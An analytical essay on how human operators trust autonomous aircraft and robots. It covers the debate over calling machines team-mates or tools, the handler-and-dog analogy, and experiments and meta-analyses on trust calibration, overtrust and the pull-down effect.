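The argument's first step understates the trouble pilots have had with autopilots. The airline pilots who asked "What is it doing now?" were using rigid functions that they could in principle have checked but often did not understand. The Air Force's system for preventing crashes into the ground has a narrow job, yet test pilots' trust in it was enough of a concern to prompt several studies. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) looked for qualities that could increase that trust, and Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, considered the effects of culture and organisation as well as the system's capability. The system takes the controls from the pilot in an emergency, so some of the unease that Lyons and colleagues link to autonomy may come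 from any machine that can act without consent, however simple its rules.

The claim that a wingman would be hard to predict has better support. Lyons and colleagues describe machines that learned by trial and error and behaved in ways people found baffling. One that learned to play the video game Pac-Man passed over nearby food to move closer to a hostile ghost. Others learned to spin as they flew spacecraft in a game where one player draws a fortress's fire while a partner shoots it from behind. The spinning made no sense to people, but a human shooter who depended on the other craft could still work with it as long as it did its part. A mistake in a game only loses points, but the example suggests that people can sometimes manage high interdependence without understanding a partner's every move.

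Constant checking also takes time that an operator may not have. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* quotes an analyst's doubt that "fighter pilots in action have time to manage semi-autonomous helpers". *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* points out that a cockpit system that monitors the pilot's own condition may be of little use if it waits for lengthy confirmation when the pilot is suddenly incapacitated.

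But a pilot who cannot check all of a wingman's decisions can still check some of them. Suppose the wingman makes 12 decisions a minute and the pilot needs five seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take the whole minute, but checking only the two that could lead to a weapon firing would take ten seconds. The US Air Force's IMPACT system works on a similar principle. Its operator chooses a "play" that tells a group of uninhabited vehicles what to achieve, and software agents work out how to carry it out. The operator can change any part of the play at any time. The agents can respond to some events by themselves, in scenarios that people have accepted in advance.

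An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the foundation for trusting an autonomous wingman already exists in the ways aviators learn to trust each other and their aircraft. A pilot's wings certify that the pilot has met known standards. Preflight tests and a plane captain's signature help the pilot trust an aircraft that other people have inspected. These checks, all made before take-off, reduce what the pilot has to take on trust, though they do not show what a wingman will do in an unforeseen fight.

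How well the argument applies depends on the kind of interdependence. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, distinguish optional interdependence from required interdependence, in which neither partner can do the job competently alone but they can do it together. A pilot who could complete the mission alone could send home a wingman they doubted. The argument applies best when the pilot depends on the wingman for survival and so doesn't have that choice.

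### From uncertainty to beliefs about intent

Even a pilot who cannot check the wingman may not need to believe that it is benevolent. Lyons and colleagues use "intent" to cover two kinds of information. A machine might report that it plans to complete the tasks in area 3, and it might add that it will do so because it knows they are important to the operator. Reporting the plan helps the operator predict what the machine will do next, and research on automation surprises already recommends this remedy. Only the stated motive calls for the kind of trust she would place in a colleague.

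Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues (2020) in which participants complied twice as often when they were shown why a route planner recommended redirecting a drone. An earlier correlation between trust and compliance also disappeared, apparently because the explanation partly replaced trust as a reason to comply. Operators who comply more often do not necessarily rely on the planner more appropriately, since an explanation can be convincing even when the route is bad. Still, the result suggests that some operators fall back on trust because they lack information, and that giving them this information can reduce their need for beliefs about the machine's character.

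Lee and See's view that automation has no intentions of its own leads to a more basic objection, that an operator who calls a machine benevolent is really judging its designer. The philosopher Philip Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes a similar relationship, in which people rely directly on artefacts that engineers "stand behind". On this view, a pilot who wonders whether a drone will help is wondering whether its makers built it to protect him and did so competently. Trust between people is also mutual, and *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* notes that automation can't trust in return, or feel guilt or betrayal as a person does.

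In reply, Lyons and colleagues expect people to begin attributing intentions to machines "in a genuine way" as the machines become more autonomous and human-like. People may well do so, but they can be sincere and still be wrong. Lyons and colleagues have a better reply in machines that learn. Suppose designers train a search aircraft by rewarding it for every square kilometre it covers. It learns that steep gullies take twice as long to search, so it leaves them until last and often runs low on battery before reaching them. The designers wanted it to find people, and its camera works as well as they promised. An operator who trusts both the designers' goodwill and the aircraft's ability to detect people will still be wrong about what it does, because she doesn't know the priority it learned.

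Lee and See's defenders can say that the designers chose a poor reward, so the operator has overestimated the designers' competence. That identifies who made the mistake, but to decide whether to rely on the aircraft tonight, she needs to know what it does when speed and thoroughness conflict, and the designers may not know either. The same problem can arise if an aircraft chooses among several goals that its designers listed but never tested in combination.

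The designer objection therefore weakens as machines learn more of their behaviour, because the designer's purpose becomes a poorer guide to the machine's priorities. This does not show that the operator needs to believe the machine is benevolent. The aircraft that avoids gullies is not unkind, and an operator who knows its habit can send a ground team to them. The case for a different kind of trust also requires that operators often cannot learn a machine's priorities in time, and that they then depend on a belief that it is on their side. Experiments are needed to test whether operators depend on such a belief.

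### A new kind of trust, or doubt about an unproven machine?

The autopilot and the wingman differ in much more than autonomy. Autopilots have been in use for decades, and a pilot can usually switch one off. The drone wingman is unfamiliar, flies on a dangerous mission, and replaces a person the pilot trusts. The pilot might recoil from it simply because nobody has shown that it can fight. Lyons and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the machine performs its assigned task acceptably well, but a pilot about to fly with it has no reason to assume this. The same pilot might refuse to land in a storm with an untried autopilot, and might feel at ease with a drone after flying with it for 500 hours.

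An experiment could separate these explanations. Pilots would fly simulated missions in which they had something to lose, such as part of their pay. The researchers would tell half of them that the wingman followed responses fixed before the flight, and the other half that it chose its own actions, but both groups would see the same recorded manoeuvres. Within each group, some pilots would first watch the wingman succeed in 45 of 50 missions, while the others would have no record to judge it by. The researchers would count how often each pilot checked the wingman, ask how often the pilot expected it to succeed, and measure performance trust and moral trust separately.

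Suppose pilots who have no record of either wingman's performance check the self-directing wingman more often than the fixed one. Finding out what removes the extra checking should reveal its cause.

| Cause of the extra checking | What should remove it |
|---|---|
| Doubt about its competence | A record of success as good as the fixed wingman's |
| Difficulty predicting it | A display of what it will do next |
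| Doubt about its intent | Evidence of whom it protects when its survival and the pilot's conflict |

If a good record were enough to settle the pilot's unease, that unease would be doubt about the wingman's competence. If the pilot needed a display of the wingman's next actions, autonomy would matter, but in the way that research on automation surprises already describes. The view of Lyons and colleagues would have its clearest support if pilots expected both wingmen to succeed equally often, could see what both would do next, and still checked the self-directing one until they learned whom it would protect. Because both wingmen perform the same manoeuvres, this design tests what pilots believe about autonomy. It would provide less evidence about trust in a wingman that really adapts, whose past 50 missions might be a poor guide to the next.

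Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) varied how much authority a security robot had and how benevolent it was, with 340 participants recruited online. An earlier experiment by Lyons, Vo and colleagues (2021) examined a security robot's reliability and stated intent. Participants rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity when its stated intent was to sacrifice itself. A full test would vary reliability, authority and intent together, with operators whose own success depended on the machine.

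## The view that calling the machine a team-mate causes the trouble

Critics of the team-mate idea think that describing machines in human terms, as with the self-sacrificing security robot, causes much of the trouble that other researchers attribute to autonomy. In their view, an operator who is told that an aircraft is a team-mate expects it to behave like one and so trusts it wrongly. Operators could then make different errors with the same aircraft depending on what it is called, and the remedy would be to describe and design it differently.

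Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute over treating machines as team-mates to two proposals from the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills supplemented their own. Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to be part of a system that made people themselves more capable.

### What people expect of a team-mate

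Clifford Nass of Stanford University led many studies showing that people treat computers socially. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon tested the claim that people readily form teams with computers. In their experiment, some of the 56 participants were told that they and the computer depended on each other. By 2007 Nass was sceptical about robots, and wrote in a paper with his student Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". Shneiderman quotes this line with approval in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*. Groom and Nass argued that calling a robot a team-mate implies that it can fill a human role and encourages people to treat it as they would a person, and that people react badly when it falls short.

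In *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), Groom explained how much people expect of a team-mate. Research on human teams suggests that members must share a goal and an understanding of the work, put the group's needs above their own, welcome their dependence on each other, fulfil their roles and trust one another. A team may never accept a member who lacks these qualities, or may reject one when problems arise. Groom and Nass thought this would happen to robots, because they have neither humanlike mental models nor a sense of self.

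Groom gives the example of a robot that has the goal of avoiding danger but enters a burning void, stays there and destroys itself. She expected its human team-mates to feel frustrated, disappointed and betrayed. People may also be frustrated when a drill overheats, but few feel betrayed by it. Feeling betrayed depends on believing that the robot was committed to the team, and it doesn't help the operator judge whether a replacement would survive the next fire.

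Groom considered conversation the most basic requirement, because without it people can't be certain that they and the robot share a goal. In 2008 no robot came close to meeting it. This part of the objection has dated. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) mentions the conversational abilities of recent AI systems as one reason for the growing interest in human-AI teams in safety-critical work. But better conversation could make Groom's other worry more serious, because she regards natural language as one of the cues that make people respond to a machine socially. An operator may expect an aircraft that talks like a colleague to have a colleague's judgement when it doesn't.

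### How a word could lead to a mistake

On this view, calling a machine a team-mate leads its operator to expect human-like behaviour from it. That expectation leads to misplaced trust, and the trust leads to confusion about who is responsible for mistakes. Suppose a rescue service looking for a missing walker introduces its search aircraft as the newest member of the team. The operator expects from it what she would expect from a colleague. If it leaves a valley early, she assumes it has a good reason and would tell her about any problem, so she marks the valley as searched without checking the aircraft's route. When a ground team later finds the walker there, she feels that the aircraft made the decision and that the mistake was not really hers.

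Groom and Nass argue for the early part of this sequence. For the later part, Shneiderman cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people can misuse human-like robots because they become emotionally attached to them, misjudge when to use them, and wrongly expect them to take responsibility.

On this view, the operator trusts the aircraft too much before its first serious failure because she credits it with a colleague's judgement, and the bad reaction that Groom and Nass describe could leave her trusting it too little afterwards. An operator who had regarded the aircraft as equipment would have expected less of it, so the same failure should disappoint her less. An experiment could test this by giving two groups identical aircraft, called a team-mate in one group and equipment in the other, and comparing the groups' trust before and after a failure.

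But some of Groom's own evidence suggests that the machine's behaviour matters as much as its name. She cites a study of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner designed to clean floors with little human involvement. Half the families in the study developed social relationships with it. They named it, talked to it and even arranged "play dates" at which several Roombas cleaned together. Groom argues that people respond this way because a robot moves about, appears to sense its surroundings and seems to make judgements, even when its designers intended only a tool. A rescue service's aircraft would still give people these cues if the service stopped calling it a team-mate.

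Shneiderman does not blame the word alone either. He thinks users should "feel fine" about describing their computers as team-mates, but he objects to designers taking the description as a guide. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that shares its title with his book, he links design that starts with machine autonomy to stock-market flash crashes, deadly failures of missile systems in the second Iraq War and fatal accidents with self-driving cars. These are weak evidence against the team-mate label, since people rarely think of a trading program or a missile battery as a colleague. If the accidents have a common cause, it is more likely that people gave machines too much authority or supervised them too little, in which case the accidents are evidence about autonomy.

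### The case for powerful tools

Shneiderman's main complaint is that the team-mate idea produces worse machines. He uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that designers should make robots social because people are willing to respond socially to them. He says Nass and his colleagues did not consider whether a less human design might perform better. The designers of one rescue robot had it send its operators text messages describing what it was "seeing", much as a person might report by radio. A photograph or video would have given the operators more detail sooner.

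He would rather designers used what computers have and people lack, such as superhuman sensors, huge databases and displays that show a lot of information at once. He calls the results "supertools", or "tele-bots" when a person controls them remotely. The da Vinci surgical robot is one of his examples of a tele-bot, since a surgeon guides its instruments from a console. He also counts drones as tele-bots, even those that hover, follow waypoints chosen by the operator and return to their take-off point automatically.

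A tele-bot can therefore be highly automated. HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Shneiderman's laboratory at the University of Maryland, presents a framework in which high human control and high automation are compatible. Tong describes it as a chart with two independent axes, which replaces the older assumption that people must lose control as automation increases. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer keeps close control of the picture. A search aircraft built in the same way would hold its height and scan for body heat while the operator chose which valleys to search.

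The framework works well when the machine and the person control different things. It doesn't remove the conflict over a single decision, because the aircraft either waits for the operator's consent before leaving a valley or it doesn't. Shneiderman gives the example of the Mars rovers, which can detect and avoid obstacles themselves while dozens of people on Earth control their various systems. Unlike a wingman under attack, a rover can usually stop and wait for instructions.

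Shneiderman also objects that computers cannot be legally liable or morally accountable, so people always are, including the pilots who fly a mission and the companies that sell the equipment. He reports that the US Air Force adopted the term "remotely piloted" for its uninhabited aircraft to make this clear. The change shows that the Air Force thought names mattered, but not that the new name made any pilot more careful. People remain legally responsible for an aircraft that is called a team-mate, but the operator may feel less responsible and so check less.

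When a tele-bot departs from the plan, its operator should take control and find out whether it is carrying out a preset function, such as returning on a low battery, or has a fault. She then sends it back or marks the rest of the valley as unsearched. This requires her to notice the departure and still be able to fly the aircraft, the two abilities that Bainbridge expected automation to weaken. Shneiderman's own history has an example of how designers can help. Astronauts rejected early windowless designs for the Mercury capsule because they wanted to see where they were going if they had to control re-entry by hand.

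### A role without human likeness

Defenders of the word "team-mate" reply that it describes what a machine does in a team and need not suggest that the machine resembles a person. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, slides for a 2023 event at the US National Academies, McNeese argued that a machine team-mate "does not imply humanness" and should not interact as a human team-mate would, but that this difference doesn't automatically make it a tool. The criteria he presented, which 76 studies had met, required at least two members working interdependently towards a common goal, including at least one autonomous machine with a unique role and a significant degree of agency.

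Working animals show how a team member can have a role without being like a human. An avalanche search dog relies on its handler to choose the slope, and the handler relies on the dog's sense of smell. Nobody expects the dog to explain its methods or take responsibility for failing to find a buried skier. McNeese recommended further study of whether human-animal teams are a suitable model for human-AI teams.

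Thinking of the machine as a tool also has limitations. *Robots in Groups and Teams* (Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on robots that work with groups and found that small changes in a robot's nonverbal behaviour and personality affected how the group behaved, including how its members dealt with each other. A designer who pictures one person using one tool may overlook such effects.

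McNeese's definition answers the objection that "team-mate" must mean something human-like, but operators who have always used the word for people may still expect human qualities from a machine. McNeese accepted part of this criticism. He warned that treating human-AI teams exactly like human ones creates unrealistic expectations, and he recommended training in which people experience realistic teamwork with machines and adjust their expectations. Groom went further and asked whether robot team-mates were the best goal for the field.

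His reply also does little to defend researchers who use "team-mate" in a richer sense. Wynne and Lyons's model of team-mate-likeness includes benevolence, and Lyons and colleagues think a pilot must attribute humanness to an autonomous wingman to work well with it. They recommend the expectations that Groom and Nass thought robots would fail to meet.

An operator who takes McNeese's view decides how to respond to an unplanned departure by considering the aircraft's role. If that role includes choosing which valley to search next, she adjusts the ground teams' work to fit. If it doesn't, she overrules the aircraft without needing to judge its intentions.

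### Interdependence and the sidekick

Some researchers try to keep the useful parts of the teamwork idea without relying on the label. Shneiderman cites ten challenges that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues set out in 2004 for making machines work as effectively as human team-mates. The challenges include making machines predictable, controllable and able to negotiate about goals. Klein and his colleagues offered the list partly as a warning about how technology can disrupt coordination.

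One of those colleagues, Jeffrey Bradshaw, later worked with Matthew Johnson and others on coactive design, a method that starts from the interdependence of people and machines. The designer divides the job into steps and asks who can do each one, who could help, and what information or control that help would require, rather than asking how autonomous an aircraft should be. The aim is a machine whose partner can observe what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it.

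Suppose the aircraft leaves a valley half searched because it estimates that the walker is more likely to be in the next one. In a system designed this way, the operator would see the change and the reason for it. If she has just heard that a ground team found the walker's glove in the first valley, she can send the aircraft back, or give it the new information and let it replan. If she can't see the change or can't redirect the aircraft, the designers have failed to support a step where she and the aircraft depend on each other. This analysis is the same whether or not anyone calls the aircraft a team-mate. But the method depends on designers foreseeing which steps will need help, which is harder when a machine learns new ways of doing the job.

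*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the metaphor of a sidekick, taken from popular and literary culture. A sidekick does some of the work and helps the other person do theirs. For example, an aircraft could search one slope and relay radio signals for ground teams on another. The paper reports applications in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, where the metaphor suggested design ideas that earlier approaches had not.

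The sidekick metaphor makes it clear that the operator has the leading role, but it helps her little when the aircraft leaves the valley. Sidekicks in stories sometimes ignore the hero's plan and rescue everyone, and sometimes wander off and need rescuing themselves, so she would still have to find out which the aircraft was doing.

### The operator as handler

Wood develops the comparison with animals furthest. He thinks people who work with opaque autonomous systems in fields such as war and medicine should regard themselves as handlers, like a soldier who works with a combat assault dog. The dog is well trained and usually reliable, but its handler can't see how it reaches a decision and knows that it may act against orders. Wood prefers this comparison to the popular image of the centaur because no part of a centaur can act independently of the rest.

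On this account, a handler's trust comes more from familiarity than from explanations. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave the way they do. Wood therefore wants handlers to join a system's training before they take it into the field. He wants them to learn what data it trains on, watch the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. After a mission, he wants them to help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. He expects this experience to give handlers a sense of when the system is about to fail, which they can use when there is no time to read an explanation.

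A handler whose aircraft leaves the valley would ask whether she has seen it do this before and what usually followed. If the behaviour is unfamiliar or could endanger someone, she calls it back. Before take-off, she must also decide whether conditions are suitable for releasing the aircraft. Wood holds that the handler must halt a strike, even one an officer has ordered, if using the system would put civilians at too much risk, and that she is responsible for what the system does, as a dog's handler is for the dog's mistakes.

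Wood also explains where the comparison with dogs fails:

- A fault in one networked system can spread to many machines, while one dog's mistake usually stays with that dog.
- Dogs make mistakes through fear or frenzy. Machines make them because of programming errors, bad or poisoned training data, or electronic attack, so a handler has to look for different warning signs.
- Dogs and their handlers can show each other sincerity. It is unclear how a machine could, even if programmers made it give the right signals.
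- Armies want machines that they can afford to lose. A strong bond could defeat that purpose, as it nearly did for a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot.

The risk of a shared fault changes how the operator should respond to an unplanned departure. If six aircraft run the same software and one leaves a valley half searched, the other five may have done the same. The operator may therefore have to recall all six and recheck every valley, whereas a dog handler would call back only the one dog.

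Wood's case rests on an analogy with dogs that doesn't establish that people can develop reliable hunches about machines. Dogs change slowly, and people have lived with them for thousands of years, whereas a software update can make a handler's feel for an aircraft out of date overnight. Wood accepts that even a familiar system can surprise its handler in new surroundings. It may also be unfair to hold a handler responsible for an act that nobody could have foreseen, especially if the manufacturer never gave her the role in training that Wood recommends.

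Wood's conclusion conflicts directly with that of Shneiderman, who expects the word "team-mate" to weaken the operator's sense of being in charge. Wood thinks people should eventually come to see such systems as collaborators, and that handlers should view them as team-mates even though they are not agents, or at least not yet. He argues that this belief is useful because an operator who thinks of an unpredictable system as a tool, like a hammer, will take too little care with it. Both could be right about different operators, since a dog's handler never supposes that the dog is in command, but a pilot may well defer to a human wingman. Wood tries to avoid that deference by placing the machine clearly below a person.

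### Five kinds of team under one name

The argument over the label is harder to settle because researchers use it for several kinds of arrangement. To check how they use it, Hughes and Habli searched for papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, and kept 53 that reported experiments, covering 54 studies in total. They classified each study by four features from the psychology of human teams: how members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how they communicate. Most of the studies fell into five types.

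| Type of team | Studies | Example | How members work | Roles | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI suggests what a picture shows and a person decides | In turn | Different | One leader |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator fly a reconnaissance mission | All together | Different | Shared |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A person and an AI do separate kitchen jobs in a cooking game | Back and forth | Different | One leader |
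| Paired equanimity | 4 | A person and an AI try to score goals in a video game | Back and forth | The same | Shared |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Several people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz | All together | The same | Shared |

Another four studies formed two pairs, and the remaining eight each had a combination of features that no other study shared.

Hughes and Habli argue that findings about one type are unlikely to transfer to another. A study of how a person and an AI share leadership in the goal-scoring game offers little help to someone designing a picture classifier, where the person always makes the final decision. The number of members doesn't identify the type, since three of the five types contain one person and one AI. A search aircraft could move between types as its job changes. When it only marks warm shapes for the operator to check, it resembles an AI assistant. If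 it plans routes while a pilot flies it and a third person studies the pictures, it belongs with the reconnaissance team.

The difference matters for trust because the person in an assistant team could do the whole job alone and can reject any recommendation, unlike a pilot who depends on a wingman. If people in a picture-labelling experiment trusted their "AI team-mate" only for its accuracy, that wouldn't show that the pilot could trust the wingman for its accuracy alone.

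Hughes and Habli struggled to explain how the AI in the largest group was more than a tool. Common definitions of human-AI teaming require the AI to have unique capabilities and people to perceive it as a team-mate. Hughes and Habli calculate that enforcing these requirements would exclude 25 of the 54 studies from research on human-AI teams. Some of the "human-AI teams" consisted of a person using a recommendation system, so critics and defenders of the team-mate idea cannot treat every team's failure or success as evidence for their view.

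The review left out papers that used only related phrases such as "human-autonomy teaming", the term Lyons and colleagues use, so it covers only part of the research on aircraft. One of the two researchers did all the classifying, and moving a study from "different roles" to "the same roles" could change its type. Hughes and Habli inferred the claim about transfer from how the teams differ and did not test whether a result from one type held in another. Findings about who should lead probably depend on the type of team, but a finding that false alarms make people ignore a machine might hold in all five types.

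## Does trust follow what the machine can really do?

The three views disagree about how autonomy and labels affect operators, but in all of them trust depends partly on how well a machine performs. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) tried to measure how much by pooling the results of separate studies to estimate an average effect. They collected 29 reports published between 1996 and 2010 and kept those that measured trust in a robot and gave enough detail to calculate an effect.

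They divided the influences on trust into those of the robot, the person and the environment, which included the task and the team. They split the robot's influences into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as its personality, its human-likeness and how close it was to the person.

Ten of the reports gave correlations, which range from −1 to +1 and measure how closely trust varied with a factor. Eleven gave experimental results, for which the table shows Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average trust measured in standard deviations.

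| Influence on trust | Correlation (number of studies) | Experimental effect, d (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | +0.34 (5) | +0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | +0.03 (5) | +0.47 (8) |
| Environment | +0.11 (4) | +0.47 (5) |
| Person | +0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

An effect of 0.71 means that the average participant who had the better robot would trust it more than about three-quarters of those who had the worse one trusted theirs. The more modest correlation of 0.34 means that differences in performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust.

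The effect of 0.71 comes from only two experiments, though their results were similar. The two experiments on personal characteristics gave effects of +0.01 and −0.88, so their average of almost zero doesn't show that such characteristics make no difference. Hancock and colleagues warned that too few studies had examined these characteristics.

A successor, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), kept the three categories and added more influences to each. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and assistive robots, the successor found that the robot's performance and attributes still had the strongest influence, but that personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots also mattered. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the successor's correlations as 0.60 for performance, 0.45 for attributes and between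 0.17 and 0.27 for everything else. These figures may be unreliable, because Kalluri says in one place that the meta-analysis covered 69 studies and in another that it covered 142.

Both analyses show that people tend to trust better robots more, but this doesn't show that their trust is well calibrated. Suppose one search aircraft finds 90% of its targets and another finds 60%, and an operator expects 99% from the first and 85% from the second. She trusts the better aircraft more, but she overestimates the first by 9 points and the second by 25.

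### When the failures come

An average success rate also doesn't show when the failures happened. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) had people take a robot through an obstacle course. Participants could let the robot drive itself or steer it with the robot's help. The researchers made the robot less reliable at different points in the run and asked participants about their trust both during the run and at the end.

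Early failures reduced trust during the run, but the loss mostly didn't show up in the questionnaires at the end. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. Both results are relevant to the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, who noted that researchers almost always measured trust once, by questionnaire, after the interaction. When the robot displayed how confident it was, participants changed how they shared the driving with it, without a matching change in trust.

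Low trust after early failures can be a reasonable response to the evidence so far. Suppose two search aircraft each fail in three of their first 20 searches, one in searches 1 to 3 and the other in searches 18 to 20. An operator who keeps count puts the first aircraft's success rate at 40% after five searches, 70% after ten and 85% after 20. She puts the second aircraft's rate at 100% through search 17 and 85% after search 20. She judges both aircraft by the same method, but for most of the 20 searches she trusts the first much less.

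Early failures do harm if they lead an operator to stop using an aircraft after five searches, because she never sees that it would have succeeded in the next 15. An operator whose aircraft succeeds in its first 17 searches may have stopped checking it by the time it begins to fail.

### What people infer from a video

People also form beliefs about a machine's competence before they have any record of its performance. Khavas, Majdi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Drone Appearance and Capability in Human Trust*, tested whether looks, noise or capability had the most influence on those beliefs. They recruited 180 people online and showed them recordings of drone flights along a basement corridor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Participants had to imagine that the drone was helping them map the ruins of a subway line.

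The researchers used two commercial drones, released in 2019 and 2020. The Elios has a protective cage and lamps, and it makes a high-pitched noise. The Mavic is quieter and has no cage or lamps. In a bright corridor the two produced equally good video, but in the dark the Elios's video was much clearer. Some participants saw only one drone. Others saw both, said which they would choose, and then rated the one the researchers assigned them. The table gives the average scores on one of the two trust questionnaires.

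| Corridor and aircraft | Participants who saw one aircraft | Participants who saw both |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, Mavic | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Bright, Elios | 52.8 | 51.9 |
| Dark, Mavic | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Dark, Elios | 55.9 | 58.6 |

The scores were almost the same in the bright corridor, where the aircraft differed only in looks and noise. In the dark, participants trusted the Elios more, and the gap was four times as wide among those who had seen both aircraft. The second questionnaire showed the same pattern.

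The Mavic's scores show that perceived competence can differ from real competence. People who saw only the Mavic gave it about the same score in the dark as in the light, even though its dark video was poor. Those who had also seen the Elios scored it lower. Viewers with nothing to compare it to apparently could not tell that the dim picture was worse than it needed to be. An operator who has used only one search aircraft may have the same difficulty.

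Khavas and colleagues also conclude that appearance influences trust about four times as much as noise. They base this on the reasons people gave for choosing an aircraft, not on the trust scores. In the bright corridor, people gave 41 reasons about appearance and 9 about noise, but they split 33 to 25 between the two aircraft, a difference that could easily be chance. The Elios's impressive looks and unpleasant noise may have offset each other. Many people mentioned the cage, which made no difference to the mapping in the video, though it might well help in a real tunnel.

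The paper reports 180 participants, but its group sizes add up to 240, and several test statistics do not match the probabilities printed beside them. The participants also had nothing to lose, so by Lee and See's definition they had little occasion to trust either aircraft.

### Following a robot that has already failed

*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that people are more willing to obey a robot that is physically present, even when its commands are irrational. The best-known example is an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016).

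A robot marked as an emergency guide first led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it went the wrong way. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit that participants had not used, although they could have left through the door they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

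All 13 people followed the robot, which is strong evidence of what most people would do in that corridor but weaker evidence of why. The experiment recorded reliance, and people can follow a machine without trusting it much if they have seconds to decide and no better idea. Some participants may have suspected a drill. Others may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding meeting rooms and still know the fire exits, which would be reasonable if different people had programmed the two functions. In the same team's earlier experiments in virtual buildings, people tended not to follow a robot that had already made mistakes, so the real smoke, the time pressure or the robot's physical presence probably made a difference.

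A hidden researcher was controlling the robot, so it was also less autonomous than it looked. Participants deferred to a machine that had a label, a bright appearance and an apparent role in the emergency. Unlike operators, they were not responsible for the robot.

### What operators of uninhabited aircraft report

Most participants in this research have been students or people recruited online. But Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, surveyed 38 operators of uninhabited aircraft. They compared operators who had at least 100 hours flying crewed aircraft to those who had fewer or none. The groups did not differ in general propensity to trust automation, but the more experienced group rated uninhabited aircraft as significantly less trustworthy.

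The survey does not show which group was right. Experienced pilots may undertrust uninhabited aircraft because they miss the sounds and movements that a pilot on board would notice. Or they may know more about what goes wrong in the air, in which case the other operators trust the aircraft too much. The groups might also operate different aircraft. Finding out would require comparing the trust ratings with the aircraft's actual failure rates.

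In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six operators about flights they had made, including searches and the collection of samples from volcanoes and rainforests. The operators had logged between 6 and 400 hours. When discussing trust in a single aircraft, they referred to their own past experience 23 times, more than to anything else, and to the aircraft's current condition 17 times. These counts are a rough guide, because the interviewers had asked about past experience, and because two other specialists who coded a sample of the transcripts at first agreed with the main researcher only about 40% of the time. Agreement rose to between 65% and 72% after they discussed their reasons.

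The operators' accounts are more informative than the counts. One said of an aircraft with good health monitoring, "I don't even look at the plane because I know that it's solid". Another said that after a fault, operators stopped trusting an aircraft as soon as it flew out of sight, because they had no other way to check it. Both tied their trust to evidence about the aircraft's condition. The first operator's confidence is justified only if the monitoring would detect anything that might go wrong.

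Soldiers have also refused to use machines that worked. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a ground robot that the US Army deployed in Iraq in 2007 to support combat. Although it was fully operational, soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) report in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* that some US Army operators of the Shadow, an uninhabited aircraft, land it manually even though its automatic landing system is highly reliable. Manual landing requires a long checklist and gives the operator more chances to make a mistake. Unlike the soldiers in Iraq, who had a reason for their distrust, these operators may be undertrusting a good system.

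### When one bad aircraft affects trust in the rest

An operator who supervises several machines has to judge each one separately, but one unreliable machine can lower the operator's trust in the others. This is called the pull-down effect. Keller and Rice described it in 2010 in research on people who used several automated aids at once. Parnell and colleagues note that Walliser and others found it again in 2016 in a realistic study of operations with several uninhabited aircraft.

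In a hypothetical example, an operator has six search aircraft. Each searches a different valley, and every valley has the same number of targets. Five of the aircraft find 90% of their targets, and the sixth, which has a damaged camera, finds 50%. The operator finds 70% when she searches by herself.

| What the operator does | Targets found |
|---|---|
| Takes over only from the damaged aircraft | 87% |
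| Relies on all six aircraft | 83% |
| Distrusts all six and searches every valley herself | 70% |

In this example, the pull-down effect does more harm than failing to notice the bad aircraft. The figures assume she could search all six valleys herself in time, so the real harm would probably be greater.

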